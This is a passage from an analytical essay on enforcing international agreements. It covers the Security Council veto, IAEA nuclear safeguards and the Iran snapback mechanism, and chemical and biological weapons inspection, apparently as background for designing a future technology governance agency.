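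Comparing Suez with Hungary helps separate the Assembly's influence from that of the United States. During the same days, Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary, and on 4 November the Soviet Union vetoed a Council draft resolution about it. The Assembly met under the same procedure and called on the Soviet Union to withdraw, but Soviet troops stayed until 1991. The Assembly did much the same in both crises, but the United States could put financial pressure on Britain and had no comparable hold over the Soviet Union.

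The UN still made a difference at Suez by assembling its first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France could hand over their positions to international troops instead of surrendering them to Egypt, which probably made withdrawal easier to accept. But the penalty for invading came from a stronger ally, the United States, and it is hard to name a state that could put similar pressure on the United States or China today.

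### Control without a veto

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international organisations run on two sets of rules. The formal rules govern ordinary business and give smaller states enough influence to make membership worthwhile. The informal rules let a leading state override the usual procedure when an important interest of its own is at stake, through means such as its access to staff and information or its influence over the agenda. Other states accept this because they want the leading state to take part, and because it does not intervene all the time. If it did, they would stop trusting the organisation.

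Stone's evidence comes mainly from economic bodies, above all the IMF, where he finds that borrowers important to the United States got easier treatment. The Security Council fits his argument less well, since the veto is written into its formal rules. Suez fits better, because the United States could not make the Council act against Britain but could use its influence in the IMF to enforce what the General Assembly had asked for.

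Permanent members also exercise informal control in the Council by threatening to use the veto. Diplomats speak of a "pocket veto" when such a threat keeps a draft resolution from reaching a vote or leads its sponsors to weaken it. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases where these threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities. There is no complete record of the threats, so any count of vetoes cast understates the veto's effect.

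Defenders of the veto say it keeps great powers inside the UN. In 2024 a Russian diplomat called it "the cornerstone" of the organisation, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (2024). History gives this view some support. The League of Nations' Assembly condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria in February 1933 without counting Japan's vote, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal the next month. Germany left the same year and Italy in 1937. No permanent member has left the UN, though the General Assembly has condemned several of them. The United States has been readier to leave bodies where it has no veto. In January 2025 it gave notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization, although money and domestic politics were also reasons.

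The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about a new technology agency without a veto. If the defenders are right, great powers would refuse to join or leave after the first serious ruling against them. If Stone is right, they might well join and then steer the agency through its budget, its staff and the intelligence it depends on. Either way, leaving the veto out of the treaty would not by itself give the agency authority over the United States or China.

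Russia also argues that the veto forces the Council to compromise. Sometimes it does, as in July 2022, when Russia vetoed a text on aid deliveries to Syria and the Council soon agreed on another. But compromise does not always prevent a veto. According to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026), on 7 April 2026 the two countries vetoed a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, even though its sponsors had weakened it several times in the hope that both would abstain.

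### The record up to 2026

By the end of 2025 the permanent members had publicly cast 318 vetoes: 155 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by Britain, 21 by China and 18 by France. Sievers and Daws point out in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that 60 of these only kept countries out of the UN. The Soviet Union cast 51 of those, sometimes against the same applicant several times. On questions of peace and security the gap between the two leading users is much smaller, with 104 vetoes by the Soviet Union and Russia and 87 by the United States.

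Many vetoes protect a permanent member's allies, so the exemption from Council action extends well beyond the five permanent members. Between 2000 and September 2025, the United States vetoed 17 draft resolutions on Israel and the Palestinians, and Russia vetoed 18 on Syria, including some that concerned chemical attacks. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution that condemned the US invasion of Panama.

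Russia blocked at least three more drafts in the first ten months of 2026, two of them together with China. Two of the three show how a veto can end something that the Council has already set up. On 17 September, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported, Russia and China stopped the renewal of a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, despite 11 votes in favour. (The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had reversed the usual effect of the veto, so that no permanent member could prevent old sanctions from returning.)

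The third veto came on 30 October, when Russia blocked an American draft that would have closed the 35-year peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara the following April and backed Moroccan sovereignty over the territory (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). A Russian draft extending the mission for a year then got only three votes. The mission ended when its mandate expired the next day, though neither side had proposed closing it that week. Any inspectorate that needs the Council to renew its mandate runs the same risk, because a permanent member can close it with a single veto.

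Most proposals for reform now ask the permanent members to restrain themselves. France and Mexico want them to give up the veto voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity. The idea has been endorsed by 107 states, but France is the only permanent member among them. Britain and France, which no longer use the veto, are among the 130 supporters of a wider code of conduct that would also limit it. China, Russia and the United States, which still use the veto, have made no such commitment.

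At the General Assembly in September 2026, many leaders called for changes to the Council. Prokerala's *World leaders demand UN Security Council reform* quotes Kenya's president, William Ruto, as complaining that the equality of nations "ends at the doors of the Security Council". CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* notes that President Trump has put forward his own Board of Peace as a possible replacement for the Council. A state that can set up a rival body has less need to accept reforms it dislikes.

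An amendment that took effect in 1965 enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen but did not change the veto. Some African governments now want permanent seats with the same privileges as the existing five, including the veto. This would correct an imbalance, since Africa has 54 UN members and no permanent seat, but each new veto would also protect another country, and probably its allies, from Council action.

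## Nuclear inspections: strict for most states, voluntary for five

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Its inspectors have the kind of access that Stalin refused in 1946, but the agency owns none of the mines and reactors that the first American planners wanted to take from governments.

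### Two classes of member

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises its right to civil nuclear energy, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

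The disarmament promise has no deadline and no inspectors. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mainly because the United States and Russia made cuts after the Cold War. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has them has joined it.

During the negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspection would burden their nuclear companies and spare their American competitors. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American plants to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. The other four nuclear-weapon states later made similar offers. Each gives the agency a list of civil plants, and the agency chooses a few to inspect. These inspections help a little with the commercial complaint, but they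 do not limit weapons.

| | Nuclear weapons | What the IAEA inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Most parties | Forbidden | All nuclear material in the country |
| China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Not forbidden | A few civil plants from a list the state offers |
| India, Israel, Pakistan (never joined) | Not bound by the treaty | Particular plants, often because a foreign supplier insisted |

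### How the inspectors work

Safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons, begin with bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books should show 1,050 kg. If inspectors measure 1,046 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for, perhaps because of measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft.

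The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In a very large plant, measurement error alone can exceed these amounts. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and short-notice visits.

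Inspectors cannot find undeclared nuclear material by checking a state's records, so they also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse single particles of uranium. The mix of isotopes in a particle shows how far the uranium was enriched, sometimes years after the equipment was removed.

Inspectors also have more access in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement the IAEA approved in 1997. These states must declare more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, and admit inspectors to other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

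When inspectors find a breach, the case goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and no veto. A majority can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The Board can also withdraw technical help, but only the Council can order all states to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto such an order.

### Iraq and North Korea: one missed, one caught

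Inspectors who check only what a government declares can miss secret nuclear work, as they did in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on secret uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors access to any site they chose, and they uncovered a large weapons programme. The earlier failure to detect it led to the Additional Protocol and wider use of environmental sampling.

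The reformed methods worked well when the IAEA next used them in Iraq. In March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later, and an American survey after the invasion confirmed this finding.

In North Korea the inspectors caught a breach early. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Samples showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more. The inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

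North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal, which the treaty allows on three months' notice if the state explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Board referred the case to the Council a second time, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

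In the earlier formula, the chance of detection was high but the expected penalty was low. China, North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner, did not want the government in Pyongyang to collapse. The Council has since imposed severe sanctions, but North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and has several dozen warheads. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

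### India: an exemption for a useful partner

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. This did not break the NPT, because India has never joined it. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear trade. From 1992 the group generally required customers outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India did not accept this condition and conducted more nuclear tests in 1998.

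In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade anyway, mainly because the United States wanted a strong partner in Asia as China grew. The suppliers decide by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted exempting India until 6 September 2008, when they gave way after heavy American lobbying. India agreed to safeguards on 14 of its 22 reactors, some of which were still under construction. It kept the other eight, and its weapons plants, closed to inspectors.

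As supporters argued, the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection than decades of exclusion had. Critics said that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that a state outside the treaty now had much of what others had received for giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which also tested in 1998, has received no such exemption, though China has continued to sell it reactors and says an older agreement permits the sales. The exemption went to a country that a great power wanted as a partner, and the deal gives other governments some reason to think they could wait out a ban.

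### Iran and the finding of June 2025

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 as a state without nuclear weapons. In 2002 an exile group exposed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, and inspectors then found years of undeclared work. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following year. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favor.

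The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, lifted those sanctions in exchange for tight limits and wider inspection. When the Council endorsed it, the American ambassador said that Iran would give up two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, according to the UN (2015). IAEA reports showed that Iran kept to the main limits until after President Trump left the deal and restored American sanctions in May 2018.

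Iran then exceeded the limits step by step. The deal allowed it to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, which is suitable for power reactors. Iran enriched uranium to as much as 60 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. By 2025 it had more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025).

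The Board's finding of 12 June 2025 mainly concerned older events. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), lists three sites that were part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018, then moved it. The Board concluded that Iran's failure to explain all this was non-compliance, and that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons.

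It did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb. President Trump later said that Iran had been two weeks from having one, but sources said American intelligence assessments did not support his claim, according to Geo News' *US and allies clash with Russia, China at UN*.

Nineteen states voted for the resolution. As DW reported, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 states abstained and two did not vote. The Board put off the formal report to the Security Council and supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. Iran responded by announcing another enrichment site.

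Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Iran's main nuclear sites. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for the war. Israel's prime minister has said he ordered preparations the previous November, so the finding can hardly have caused the attack, although it gave Israel a convenient argument.

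### How snapback turned the veto around

American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran feared that if Iran cheated after sanctions were lifted, Russia or China would veto their return. The negotiators therefore wrote an unusual clause, known as "snapback", into Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. The clause was designed to let sanctions return despite a veto.

1. A state taking part in the deal notified the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance of the commitments.
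2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If that resolution failed, for lack of nine votes or because of a veto, the old sanctions resolutions applied again at midnight after the thirtieth day.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the vote | Should the Council impose sanctions? | Should the Council keep sanctions lifted? |
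| Result if no resolution passes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Effect of one veto | Prevents sanctions | Brings sanctions back |

Either Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by sending the notification and vetoing the resolution to continue the relief. Germany could also send the notification, but it had no veto, so it needed the resolution to fail for another reason. Russia could vote to continue the relief but could not make the Council grant it.

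In the earlier example, sanctions against a state that could block them had only a 2 per cent chance of passing. A clause like this raises that chance to nearly 100 per cent, and the expected loss from 0.8 units to nearly 40, as long as all states apply the sanctions.

Russia and China could accept this because the clause applied only to Iran and would expire after ten years. The resolution also stated that the deal set no precedent for any other state. The two countries temporarily gave up their power to protect a partner, but all permanent members could still protect themselves.

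The clause was also one-sided. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran had no equivalent way to penalise it, because a notification from Iran could only have brought back sanctions on Iran itself. Iran's main remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments. When the United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, most of the Council rejected the attempt on the grounds that the United States was no longer a participant.

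Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The clause would expire on 18 October, and Russia would chair the Council that month. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed without a veto, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. They included a ban on enrichment and restrictions on arms, finance and shipping.

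Russia argued that the Europeans had not first exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. Iran added that the Europeans had lost the right to use the clause by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits. At the UN, the British representative replied that a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed was a serious breach. Resolution 2231's wording favours Britain on this point, since it only "encourages" participants to settle matters through the deal's procedures. Iran's complaint has more weight as a matter of fairness, because the United States abandoned the deal first.

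### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning in law, but they have obstructed them in practice. They and Iran hold that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, taking the whole Iranian nuclear file off the Council's agenda, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The European states and their allies hold that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have ended.

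In March 2026 the two countries tried to stop the Council from discussing the sanctions committee. Reuters (2026) reported that other members overruled them by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The two countries could not veto that decision because it was procedural, but they could veto the renewal of the expert panel, and did so in September. A week before that veto, the committee still had no chair, according to The National (2026).

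The snapback clause solved the problem of reaching a decision, but it did not provide staff to monitor the sanctions or make Russia and China obey them. Sanctions of this kind do the most harm when the target's main trading partners apply them. The restored measures gave willing governments a legal duty to act, but many already had sanctions of their own.

### Inspection after the bombing

Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 attacks. That September, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed with Iran on how inspections could resume, but the agreement set no deadlines. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran formally cancelled the agreement in November, after the agency's Board passed another resolution demanding information and access.

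A much larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. A memorandum in June was supposed to end it. The Irish Times' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) points to its vague wording, which left the nuclear programme to a second phase of talks. In early December those talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States said it was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz.

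The Board kept passing resolutions during the war. On 10 June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to regret that Iran had done nothing to remedy its non-compliance, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Board had put off a formal report to the Security Council a year earlier, and now said only that it was ready to consider one. Such a report would probably not lead to any new penalty, since Russia and China could veto it.

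Since June 2025, inspectors have visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the amount of unverified uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This fits Grossi's estimate that Iran could make up to ten bombs from it after further work. The IAEA normally checks such material every month but has not done so for about 17 months.

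The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the first attack. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. The agency had little earlier information about the plant because Iran refuses to apply a rule requiring it to hand over designs as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant.

Iran says normal inspection is impossible while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption of inspections reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and demanded that the IAEA keep what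 it learns confidential.

At the Board's meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Both sides have a point. The treaty does not let Iran suspend its safeguards duties because another state has attacked it. But accurately revealing where the uranium is would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it, much as Iraqi openness in the 1990s would have helped Saddam Hussein's enemies find him.

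The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025, which must have slowed any attempt to enrich more uranium. They also left the IAEA unable to say where the existing uranium was. A state that wants a few bombs may need only the uranium it already has and a small hidden plant, so losing track of the uranium could matter as much as destroying the centrifuges.

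### Does inspection deserve the credit?

The attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has gone far better than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them now: the five recognised nuclear states and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

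Alliances and threats deserve much of the credit. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build weapons but had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons work and stopped under American pressure, since each depended on the United States for its defence. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions since the 1970s has deterred dependent states from starting at all. This would explain why sanctions look ineffective in practice, since the governments that go ahead anyway, such as North Korea's, are those with the least to lose from a break with Washington.

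Treaty membership seems to matter as well, though its effect is hard to measure because states with no interest in the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The effects of inspection and outside pressure can't be neatly separated either. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, allies and rivals impose most of the penalty, and deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

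The exemptions are harder to defend. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's inspected plants, yet neither accepts full inspection itself. Both have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm its own. Their attacks may also have made nuclear weapons more attractive. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and its government fell to a NATO-backed uprising in 2011. Russia invaded Ukraine despite promising in 1994 to respect its borders. Nobody has invaded North Korea since it tested a bomb. Each of these events had other causes, but a government that fears attack could easily conclude that it would be safer with nuclear weapons than under inspection.

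Brazil and Argentina are the best evidence that inspection can reassure rivals as well as expose cheats to punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s both ran secret enrichment programmes, and each suspected the other. They opened their plants to each other, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, and later joined the NPT. The return of civilian government in both countries made this much easier. But neither had an American guarantee like Japan's, and each most wanted proof that its neighbour was not building a bomb.

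## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors, one without

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid the weapons to every member, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Nearly every country has joined both. The chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, while the biological treaty has only a small support office in Geneva.

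Both treaties define a weapon mainly by its purpose. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, forbids all relevant materials unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule therefore covers undiscovered pathogens. It also requires an inspector who finds a suspicious substance to judge what it is for.

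| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | 1997 | 1975 |
| Reports by members | Compulsory, on weapons and industry | Yearly reports, voluntary in practice |
| Routine inspections | Yes | None |
| Inspections at another member's request | Yes, at short notice | None |
| Where a complaint goes | OPCW, which can refer it to the Security Council | Security Council |

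### Counting what states declare

A state that joins the chemical treaty must declare any chemical weapons it has, the plants that made them, and the parts of its civilian industry that handle chemicals of concern. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists, from substances with almost no use except as weapons to substances that industry uses in bulk. Inspectors visit declared plants to compare the records with the equipment and sometimes take samples.

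The OPCW conducted more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. It had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared, which left many uninspected after 17 years. The same account describes routine inspections as cooperative events in which inspectors check a state's declaration. They are of limited use against a government that leaves a plant out of its declaration, as nuclear inspectors had already learned in Iraq.

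The OPCW has had its best results in overseeing the destruction of declared weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes, nearly all of it Russian or American. Inspectors watched as Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, though both had missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012. The other members let them continue with extra reporting and no penalty, which was sensible, since both were still destroying their stocks and nobody could have made them go faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, draws on this treaty, among others, in its plan to halt large AI training runs.

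### The inspection nobody has requested

Under the treaty, one member can demand a challenge inspection of a secret site in another. The United States proposed such inspections in 1984 but backed away from unlimited access in 1991 because its own military sites would have been open too. The resulting procedure is a compromise, set out in the treaty and in an annex reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

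1. A member names a site in another member's territory and explains its suspicion. The accused state has no right to refuse.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive. This takes three-quarters of its members, or 31 votes.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
4. The two sides may argue about the boundary of the area, but the team must get inside within 108 hours of landing. In the meantime it can monitor vehicles leaving the site.
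5. Inside, the state may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to some rooms, but must then make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

As with the snapback clause on Iran, the inspection goes ahead unless enough states vote against it, and no great power can block it alone. The last step is meant to ease the trade-off between verification and military secrecy.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The OPCW has only practised them, including in a trial inspection in the United States that ended in the summer of 2001, according to an OPCW news list. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme but never asked for an inspection there.

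A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. It would have to reveal some of what its spies know, and four and a half days may be long enough for the accused state to remove the evidence. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. It can also demand an inspection in return.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, when they bombed Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. It questions their choice of one target, a research centre at Barzah where OPCW inspectors had found no banned activity the previous November. A challenge inspection would have been lawful and might have settled what the buildings were for. But the three governments wanted to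 punish Syria for using chemical weapons, which an inspection could not have done.

### American exceptions and the removal of José Bustani

In the 1998 law that put the chemical treaty into effect in the United States, Congress limited what inspectors could do there. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples abroad for analysis. The treaty allows no reservations to its articles, so a refusal would breach it. No president has had to use this power against a challenge inspection, but it gives other governments one more reason to doubt that demanding one in the United States would work. Critics warned that other countries would copy the exemptions.

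In 2002 the United States went further and had the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, removed. The members had unanimously re-elected Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, in 2000. American officials accused him of mismanaging the budget and of acting without consulting members. Bustani said they really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

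An American motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Executive Council in March. Washington then called a special conference of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget, and delegates feared that it would stop paying or leave. The OPCW had serious money troubles, so the complaints about management had some basis. Still, the invasion of Iraq eleven months later makes Bustani's account easier to believe.

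The International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment cases for many international bodies, ruled in 2003 that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful because officials cannot be independent if member states may dismiss them at will. It awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in damages, but he did not get his job back. His dismissal resembles what Randall Stone calls informal control, since the United States had no veto in the OPCW and got its way through money and the threat of leaving.

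### Syria, and the members' way around a veto

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. Russia and the United States negotiated the terms. By mid-2014, about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country despite the civil war. But chlorine attacks began that spring, and sarin attacks resumed later.

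The OPCW can deploy a team in under 24 hours, and its director-general can start an inquiry into serious allegations without a formal request from a member (International Peace Institute, 2017). But the team it sent to Syria had a mandate to establish only whether anyone had used chemical weapons. To find out who had, the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW inquiry in August 2015, with Russia voting in favor.

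The inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the inquiry's renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the inquiry reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In November, Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the inquiry, which then closed. Russian diplomats complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, a real weakness that closing the inquiry did not correct.

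Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto. Britain had an additional reason to act because it blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018. On 27 June 2018 a special conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, China, India and Iran were among the 24. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. It and its supporters also opposed the OPCW's next budget, but lost that vote too.

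In April 2020 the new team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of breaking the ban on using chemical weapons, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. Further reports blamed the government for two more attacks, including the one on Douma.

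Losing a vote in The Hague was a trivial penalty for a government that had survived American air strikes. The OPCW can refer a grave case to the Security Council, but Russia could veto any sanctions there. The members had restored the finding of guilt but could not add a punishment. The findings remained on an official record that Russia could not erase, and that record became useful when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to the old programme, several times as many as Assad had declared.

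The OPCW has done less about Russia itself. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine, which Russia denies. OPCW teams visiting Ukraine at its government's request have confirmed riot-control gas in samples from the front, and the treaty forbids using that gas in war. No member has demanded a challenge inspection in Russia. Members showed their disapproval most clearly in November 2023, when they did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, although it remains a full member.

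### Biological weapons after 1972

The biological treaty has no inspectors partly because its negotiators did not think the weapons important enough to justify inspections. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, on advice that such weapons were unreliable and that the country could deter attacks by other means. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its soil, and the United States accepted a ban without them because it was giving up the weapons anyway.

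The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official text, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated inside nominally civilian institutes, which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could prove otherwise without the right to inspect. The Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

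Both sides of the debate over inspection cite what happened next. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four of the institutes. They left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, while their hosts insisted the work was on vaccines. In 1992 Russia agreed to further visits, including to military sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years and the main military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. The trained visitors recognised the programme, but they needed a defector to tell them where to look, and they could not prove it to a government that denied everything.

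### The protocol that the United States refused

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the treaty. The 2001 draft would have created an organisation similar to the OPCW. States would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, and could have investigated a suspected site if the organisation's council approved. On 25 July 2001 the United States announced that it would not accept the draft or any amended version.

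The main US argument was that biology is almost entirely dual-use: the same equipment serves peaceful and hostile purposes. Fluegel (2025) notes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists have since come to think true verification may be impossible for this reason. An observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme, and a biological weapons programme needs no large stockpile that an inspector could count.

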